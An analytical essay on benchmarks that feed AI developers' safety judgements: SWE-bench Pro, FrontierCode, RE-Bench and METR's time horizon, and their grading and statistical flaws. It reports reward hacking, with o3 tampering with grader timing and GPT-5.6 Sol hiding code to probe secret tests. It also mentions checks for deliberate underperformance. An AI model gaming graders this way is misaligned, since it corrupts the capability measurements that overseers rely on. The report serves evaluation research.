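When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into three sets. The 731 public tasks and 858 held-out tasks come from open-source projects with licences such as the GPL, which place conditions on reuse. Scale expects these licences to discourage companies from training on the code. The remaining 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups.

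The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, and the reference solutions change 107 lines on average. Human experts also wrote a list of requirements for each task, sometimes with the names of the functions that the tests use. This should have prevented failures like the one in pylint.

Early scores on SWE-bench Pro were low. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The gap could indicate contamination, but the startups' code used in the private tasks may simply be harder to work with. OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

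Other organisations were also moving to SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the new suite on its public dashboard because developers were shifting to it from SWE-bench Verified.

In May 2026, the company Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro alongside DeepSWE, its own competing benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each suite, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge the results. SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve stood to benefit from this result, and 30 tasks per suite is a small sample.

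Error rates like these would inflate the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones. If a model truly solves a share *p* of the tasks, its expected score is 0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*). A model that solves 10% would score about 15%, while one that solves 60% would score 49%. For a safety test, understating strong models is the worse error. The formula is only a rough guide, since its maximum is 76% and the best models have scored higher.

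OpenAI then audited the suite it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the suite was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation.

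Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but if 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of these passes are probably undeserved, because OpenAI found that some tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the suite, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. Other faults, including overly strict tests and misleading instructions, can make a capable model fail.

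SWE-bench Pro had these problems because its tasks were made in the same way as SWE-bench Verified's, from changes in the history of real projects and the tests that came with them. Restrictive licences and private code can reduce contamination, but they don't make a test fair. Anyone who had followed OpenAI's advice and switched to SWE-bench Pro was still relying on a benchmark with similar shared faults.

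The effect was probably smaller on safety decisions than on public comparisons of models. OpenAI says the results of such tests inform its safety decisions, but by the time it withdrew its recommendation, its published tests of AI self-improvement no longer included any version of SWE-bench. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview list SWE-bench Pro scores among the results for general ability.

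Widespread use also made the faults easier to find. Two companies were able to audit SWE-bench Pro within a few months because its tasks were public.

### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the change

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a newer suite, FrontierCode, to measure what METR's maintainers were judging. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. The maintainers decide which requirements are essential. A solution that misses any of these scores zero, and one that meets them all earns points for quality as well.

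Several of the grading methods address faults that OpenAI found in the older suites. If a correct solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to fit it, which would have let the agent's solution pass in the pylint example. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there have not detected the problem. Before a task enters the suite, its author tries to get a bad solution past the grader and checks that the grader accepts an unusual but valid one.

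Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading accuracy on SWE-bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as a reduction in wrongly accepted solutions and in another as a reduction in all grading errors.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. It has 43% more essential requirements and puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Cognition also corrected more of the material it took from real projects, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. The new version separates models much better. The eight models that Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version and between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top.

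A low score on FrontierCode is still weak evidence that a model is safe. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, but the solution failed an essential requirement because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. A maintainer has good reason to care about that, but a model that made this mistake could still speed up AI research a great deal.

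FrontierCode could also become the next suite that everyone depends on. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, and it has opened the evaluation to all model developers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers the version between the two, is labelled "Not enough info". If several developers relied on FrontierCode for safety decisions, they would all depend on the same maintainers' judgements and the same grading software, and outsiders would have no public copy of the tasks to audit.

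## RE-Bench, seven research-engineering tasks behind several safety judgements

RE-Bench's graders measure how well the result works, for example how many seconds a program takes or how accurately a model predicts text, whereas SWE-bench's check whether new code passes the tests that came with somebody else's fix. The agent can name its functions as it likes and use any method the rules allow, so RE-Bench largely avoids the unfair tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But RE-Bench has no pass mark, so someone has to decide how high a score should cause concern. From 2025 until at least May 2026, Google DeepMind's judgements about automated AI research depended on that decision.

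### Seven problems with no set answer

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has seven "environments", each with a machine-learning problem, a computer to work on, and a starting solution that the agent tries to improve.

| Environment | What the agent must do | What the grader measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its behaviour | Running time |
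| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast code for one calculation on a graphics chip | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal table of words is scrambled | Error in predicting text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best design for a much larger one | Quality of the prediction |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, without using division or exponentials | Error in predicting words |
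| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a useful chatbot | Share of comparisons the chatbot wins |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontests | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the Rust programming language | Share of problems solved |

Seconds, error rates and percentages cannot be averaged directly, so METR converts each result to a common scale:

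normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

An agent scores 0 if it improves nothing, 1 if it matches the reference, a strong solution written by a human, and more than 1 if it does better. METR takes the logarithm of running times before scoring them, so halving a time earns the same credit whether the program started at 300 seconds or at 100.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate one score. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the script initially took 300 seconds. The human reference cut this to 94 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 47. With logarithms, the model's score is (ln 300 − ln 47) ÷ (ln 300 − ln 94), which is 1.85 ÷ 1.16, or about 1.60. Without logarithms, it would be 253 ÷ 206, or 1.23. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline, which matches the ratio of the two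 times (94 ÷ 47) but neither score. Readers who see "1.23", "1.6" and "double" in different places could easily take them for three different results.

### Expert scores and the time budget

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference score of 1 in 24%, so a score of 1 is a high mark for a day's work. The human data for any single environment are thin, with an average of about ten attempts for each of the seven.

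Wijk and colleagues then compared experts with the best agents of 2024, giving both the same total time per environment. With two hours, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

Those agents are long out of date, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the time budget. From the same tasks, agents and people, someone could have reported that AI agents had far surpassed human experts at research engineering by quoting only the two-hour result, or the opposite by quoting only the 32-hour result.

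The experts' 32 hours combine separate attempts rather than one unbroken session, and an agent can divide its time in the same way. In this method, called best-of-*k*, the agent makes *k* attempts and the evaluator counts only the best.

Best-of-*k* scoring rewards inconsistency. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 in nine attempts out of ten and 1.2 in the tenth. Its average score is 0.57, but its expected best-of-16 score is about 1.07, because it has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of scoring 1.2 at least once in 16 attempts. Best-of-16 scoring therefore makes the agent appear to beat the reference solution, although it falls well short in most attempts.

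Both figures are correct. If a company can run many copies of a model and easily recognise the best result, best-of-16 is the better guide to what the company would get. Picking the best of many results works for speeding up a program, because anyone can time each version, but it works less well when judging a result takes as long as producing it.

People also benefit from repeated attempts. If each expert had an independent 24% chance of reaching the reference, at least one of four experts would reach it 67% of the time. It is therefore fairer to compare an agent's 32-hour score with the best score from a small group of experts working separately than with one expert's score from one day.

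### How Google DeepMind used the scores

Google DeepMind was already using RE-Bench as its autonomy test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the AI Agent Index, a public database hosted at MIT. In November 2025, Google DeepMind found Gemini 3 Pro's aggregate score "substantially below the alert threshold".

For each of the five tasks it used, Google DeepMind allowed the model 16 two-hour attempts, to match METR's 32-hour budget. It ran 24 attempts per task, repeatedly drew random samples of 16, and recorded the best score in each sample. If it put each attempt back after drawing it, as is usual with this method, the best of the 24 would appear in about half the samples, so one lucky attempt could raise a task's score considerably. For the Scaling Law Experiment, the company used the average score instead, because the agent cannot see its score on that task and so could not pick out its best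 attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three tasks.

Three months later, the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model's score was still below the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had therefore slightly beaten the human reference solutions on average, with a score that Google DeepMind had called substantially below the threshold. Neither document gives the threshold as a number, so outsiders can work out only that it is higher than 1.27.

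A high threshold makes sense because the scores come from the best of 16 attempts and the tasks are short and clearly defined. Google's automation level also requires a model that can do all the work of a research team, which is much more than matching a reference solution on five problems.

However, a high threshold does not fit well with Google DeepMind's argument for using RE-Bench. The company reasons that the suite covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that performs poorly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This reasoning is sound for ruling out risk while models fail the tasks, but it is little help in judging a model that does better than the reference. For such a model, the company needs some reason to think that a score of 1.27 is safe and that some higher score would not be, and it has published no evidence that connects scores on this scale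 to the work of a research team.

The company's inference from automation to acceleration is even weaker, because a tool can speed up a team without being able to replace it. If programming takes half of a team's time and a model makes that work four times as fast, the team works 1.6 times as fast overall, even if the model can do nothing else.

The rise from 1.04 to 1.27 may also overstate the difference between the models. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for reasoning, but does not mention that mode when it describes the earlier RE-Bench runs. The stronger setting is the right one for a safety test, which should measure what the model can do at its best.

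### One set of runs, several models

RE-Bench scores also supported judgements about models that were not tested on the benchmark. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable. In May 2026, the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* likewise relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the company ran additional threshold tests only for hacking. Including Gemini 2.5 Pro, RE-Bench contributed to verdicts on at least five models.

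Google DeepMind calls part of this reasoning a "safety buffer". If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but a score that understates one model's abilities can also mislead the company about later models.

By August 2026 the company was giving a different kind of reason. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) places that model below the alert threshold for both levels of AI research capability without naming a suite. The company explains that the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not chain them into a whole research project without human help. RE-Bench could not have shown this, because each attempt covers one task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) then relied on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash to make the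 same judgement about the next model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the model, released in October, with the formal thresholds, then adds a broader assessment of the risks from automated AI research. That assessment's main findings are that AI is not significantly accelerating research from end to end and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company describing the broader assessment as one of how far automation has gone inside Google DeepMind.

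This evidence is closer to what Google's thresholds describe, because the acceleration level is about whether AI has sped up progress, and a company can look for that in its own projects. But outsiders cannot repeat a review of Google DeepMind's internal work the way they can download RE-Bench and repeat a test. thezvi notes that all the major developers are moving towards such overall judgements, and argues that these judgements work only if the people making them take safety seriously.

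### Other developers, METR and the government institutes

Other assessors used RE-Bench less. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it supplemented SWE-bench and its two internal suites with a METR task about removing duplicate data, but that task is not one of RE-Bench's seven.

Anthropic's first internal suite nevertheless partly overlaps with RE-Bench. It includes writing fast code for chips and training a language model, alongside forecasting, a new compiler and teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move. A fault in METR's grader would not have affected Anthropic's scores on these tasks. But if skill at making code run faster is a poor guide to research ability, both companies' tests would give that skill too much weight.

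The government institutes mostly used other tests, but METR has used RE-Bench tasks to test new models and includes some of them when it calculates time horizons. Amazon also used RE-Bench in 2025, when it evaluated its model Nova Premier against the company's threshold for automated AI research. A flaw in the suite could therefore have affected Google DeepMind's and Amazon's verdicts as well as METR's. However, most of the known dependence is between Google DeepMind's verdicts on successive models, which is a narrower problem than a monoculture across the industry.

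### Reward hacking

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on RE-Bench. The model tried to exploit the scoring method in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30%. On HCAST, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7%. In one RE-Bench environment it cheated every time. In some attempts it tampered with the way the grader measured time, and in others it found an answer the grader had already calculated. Telling the model not to cheat made little difference.

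RE-Bench usually shows the agent the whole scoring program and HCAST usually does not, which METR suggested might explain the gap between the two suites. Showing the program makes the tasks more like real research, because researchers normally know what they are trying to improve and can measure their progress. But it also lets the agent look for mistakes in the scoring.

Best-of-*k* makes the problem worse. If an agent cheats in 30% of attempts, the chance that it cheats in at least one of 16 attempts is 99.7%. Even at a rate of 1%, the chance is 15%. A successful cheat often gets a higher score than any honest solution could, so it is likely to be the attempt that counts. An evaluator who checks a few random attempts may miss it, and would do better to check the winning ones.

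How evaluators treat cheating can reverse a conclusion. METR found that o3 would have scored well above the human experts if the model's exploits had counted as real solutions, but it had no lead once METR rejected them.

Evaluators are right to score cheating attempts as zero, but those scores don't show what the model could have done without cheating. An agent that cheats in every attempt at a task may be unable to do it, or may have found an easier route to a high score. In a rule-out test, an evaluator who takes the zeros as evidence of inability could underestimate a dangerous model. To avoid this, the evaluator needs to get honest attempts, for example by repairing the grader and running the task again.

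Google DeepMind found a milder case in its Gemini 3 Pro transcripts. With little time left, the model decided to rerun the scorer in case the score came out higher by chance. If scores vary by chance, an agent that repeatedly scores the same solution and submits the best result will raise its score without improving the solution.

The company does not report how often Gemini 3 Pro cheated on RE-Bench. Undetected cheating does little to weaken the company's conclusion, because cheating that the grader accepts raises the score, and the score was still below the threshold.

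Errors that lower scores are more worrying, and Google DeepMind looked for some of them by sampling transcripts and running an automated check for 12 kinds of failure, including faulty tool calls and error messages from the test environment. It also looked for signs that Gemini 3 Pro was deliberately doing badly. Its staff found no cases of this, though they did find cases in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment.

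These checks could not show how much better Gemini 3 Pro would have done with a different scaffold. Google DeepMind used METR's scaffold from the original study, so it tested a model from late 2025 with tools designed for 2024 models. Using the same scaffold makes the results easier to compare with METR's, but it may also have lowered them. The two-hour limit on each attempt may have lowered them too, if the model could have made good use of more time.

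### What seven tasks can establish

RE-Bench has advantages that few other suites share. Its human baseline comes from experts who worked on the same problems for a full day, and its tasks resemble paid research engineering work. Most of its scores have no fixed upper limit, so the suite can still distinguish between strong models after they pass the human reference, although tasks scored on runtime are limited by how fast a program can run.

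As long as models scored poorly on RE-Bench, their scores were good evidence that they could not replace research engineers. Failure on seven different tasks is stronger evidence than failure on one, because a single faulty task is unlikely to explain all seven failures.

High scores are harder to interpret, partly because an average can hide a serious weakness. Four scores of 1.5 and one of 0.35 would average 1.27, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. If the task with the low score tests something every research team needs, the 0.35 is more informative than the average. Evaluators should look at the lowest scores first if they want to rule out full automation, and at the highest if they are worried about acceleration, since a model that is excellent at even one common job could save researchers a lot of time.

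Five or seven tasks may also not represent research engineering in general. The confidence intervals in Google DeepMind's report show how much scores might change if the company ran the same tasks again, but not how much they might change with different tasks. Suppose a model's true ability varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if every score were measured perfectly, the usual 95% interval for the model's average over all tasks of this kind would extend about 0.6 either side of a five-task average, or nearly 0.5 either side of a seven-task average. An average of 1.27 on five tasks would then be compatible with a general average from about 0.65 to 1.9.

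That calculation treats the tasks as a random sample, but METR chose them to fit into a day, start from working code and end with a number a program can calculate. Researchers also spend months on projects whose aims change along the way, and decide which problems are worth the effort. Adding more eight-hour tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not show whether a model can do that other work.

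## HCAST and METR's time horizon, one measurement with many users

Each RE-Bench problem takes about a day of skilled work, so the suite is a poor measure of models too weak to make progress on any of them. METR therefore combined five of the problems with many shorter tasks, mostly from HCAST, and expressed a model's result on the whole collection as a length of time, called the time horizon. The time horizon has become one of the most quoted measurements in AI. Safety researchers, forecasters and investors all use it, but only METR can produce it because most of the tasks are private.

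### Tasks from a second to more than a day

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to put six years of models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

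In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and called it Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15 old ones.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time per task | Tasks with public solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short software tasks | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 |
| HCAST | 157 | about a minute to more than 8 hours | 28 |
| RE-Bench | 5 | about 8 hours | 5 |

One published HCAST task is to write a program that processes payments and avoids duplicates. The payments arrive at different times, from different time zones and in different currencies, and the program has to match pairs of them by approximate rules. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, notes that the specification is 3,000 words long and that METR's data give a human time of 23 hours 37 minutes. The task comes in several versions, and the hardest includes all the rules about time zones. METR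 calls a group of similar tasks like this a family.

To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

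Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four human attempts per task. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for the long tasks. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the other 26.

The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knew the code well would probably need less time.

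### From passes and failures to a number of hours

METR runs each model six to eight times on every task and marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's human time:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are two numbers that METR's program chooses for each model so that the curve matches its results as well as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t* ÷ *h* is 1 and the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

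horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a model with *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the curve predicts a success rate of 91% on a 15-minute task, 70% on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours, because 1/p − 1 is 1/4 when p is 0.8. If β were 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 3.8 hours. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 are close to the first case, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes.

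The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can keep working, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean an even chance on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

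METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, to keep large families from dominating the fit. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Who uses the result

METR's safety judgements have depended on the time horizon. In August 2025 METR used GPT-5's time horizon to decide whether the model posed any of the three dangers that most worried METR. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported METR's test of that model. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

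Others use the published figures unchanged. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large survey of research on AI's capabilities and risks. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study the chart and that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the longest horizon.

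Forecasters depend on METR's time horizon most directly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast based on Time Horizon 1.1, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and treated this as a sign of artificial general intelligence within a few years, with a median of three. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. That March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her software forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

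A METR evaluation, the International AI Safety Report and a forecast of this kind all rest on the same 228 tasks, so someone who reads all three may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. But a forecaster who openly cites METR isn't claiming to have tested anything, and a developer making a decision can use METR's result as a real second opinion. For example, a broken task in SWE-bench could have misled OpenAI about GPT-5 but would not have affected METR's figure.

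### Mistakes that reached every user

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program contained a penalty that made every curve too shallow. This made the 50% horizon too long for strong models and tended to make it too short for weak ones. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By widening the gap between weak and strong models, the error had also made progress look somewhat faster than it was. Every earlier extrapolation from the chart contained the same error, however carefully it was done.

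The change of tasks in January had a larger effect on some models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, which raises the yearly growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. Forecasts based on the chart would therefore have differed noticeably before and after the change, even though the models were much the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the larger collection an improvement.

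METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own program, Vivaria, to the UK institute's Inspect. That could have introduced another shared fault, so METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new tasks, METR compared three models and got very similar results with both programs. Most of the change in the published horizons came from the change in tasks and from chance.

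### How precise the horizons are

Alexander Barry examined the remaining uncertainty for METR in March 2026 and considers the choice of tasks its most important source. About 230 tasks in about 80 families cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the estimate depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. METR estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. The resulting 95% intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of four hours might mean anything from two to eight.

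Barry also found that a model's 50% horizon can fall when the model does better. When he changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and because the collection has no tasks over 30 hours, few results on long tasks constrain it. With the failures removed, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

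Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on families left out of the fit gave all models the same slope.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian improved on that version by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Outside that range, human time tracks difficulty fairly well, which supports METR's basic idea.

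The human times are a weaker part of the measurement. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high by chance. Correcting for this might cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though he stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

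METR averages human completion times over successful attempts only, so a task that defeats most people can look no harder than one that everybody finishes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the failures and got horizons 28–47% longer. He also tested the effect of a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people, which moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

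The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the rate of growth would stay the same. So the trend deserves more confidence than any single horizon. That is some reassurance for forecasters, but a judgement about whether a particular model is dangerous depends on that model's horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the trend could be wrong as well.

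In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people on contrived tasks, and that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. The statistical work answers part of this objection, since the time people take on a task does predict how hard it is for models. But it can't show that the tasks resemble real jobs, and METR itself says they are much cleaner than most paid work.

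### Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

About 15% of the tasks have public solutions, which a model might have seen in training. Barry therefore recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and this model, its successor, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on the chatbot task, from 25% to 100% on the Rust contest task, from 25% to 86% on the scaling-law task and from 50% to 100% on repairing the scrambled model. On one public HCAST task, finding a formula that fits some data, it rose from 0% to 83%.

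METR asked Anthropic about contamination, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks of its own and found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. RE-Bench's tasks involve optimisation, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because the model was also unusually strong on Anthropic's internal optimisation tasks.

The comparison cannot distinguish memorisation from skill at optimisation. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole type of work. A model that had memorised the answers and a model that was skilled at optimisation would both do worse. New, private optimisation problems of similar difficulty would be a better test. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified was easier to establish because OpenAI got models to reproduce the fixes.

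Even if every score was earned honestly, a handful of the 228 tasks changed the estimate for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, by almost five hours. They mattered so much because the model could already do most of the shorter tasks and there were few long ones. So the suite that Google DeepMind used to judge its Gemini models also helped set the time horizons that forecasters used for every developer's models.

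### When the tasks ran out

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that this made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. The 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had helped for a while. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate under the old collection to 2.3 times under the new one. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the new collection as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

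As a benchmark saturates, the upper limit of a time horizon estimate becomes imprecise before the lower limit does. This is a particular problem for safety, because ruling out a danger depends on the upper limit. Suppose a company believes that no model could replace its researchers without a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours. An interval of 2 to 8 hours would rule out that danger, but an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours would not, even though its central estimate of 12 hours is far below 40.

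### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, how METR treated cheating made an even larger difference. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard scaffold. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the task's secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

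METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

As with o3 on RE-Bench, counting the cheating as failure doesn't show what the model could have done honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids that problem, but it left METR with no results for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating as success measures how well the model can cheat on the test. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

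METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but it made the outside assessment less independent. If OpenAI's scores had understated the model's capabilities, OpenAI and METR could both have made the same mistake, and METR could no longer have used its separate collection of tasks to correct it.

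OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's text before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Longer tasks and other measures

METR could have stopped using time horizons at that point. A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues for this because few jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are self-contained, so longer horizons mean less and less for real work. The comment suggests alternatives, such as having AI judges estimate task difficulty after checking them against known cases, which would avoid paying people to spend weeks on each task.

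METR kept the time horizon and added to it. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take humans much longer, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement. For its investigation at Anthropic the same month, METR used an index that combines many benchmarks.

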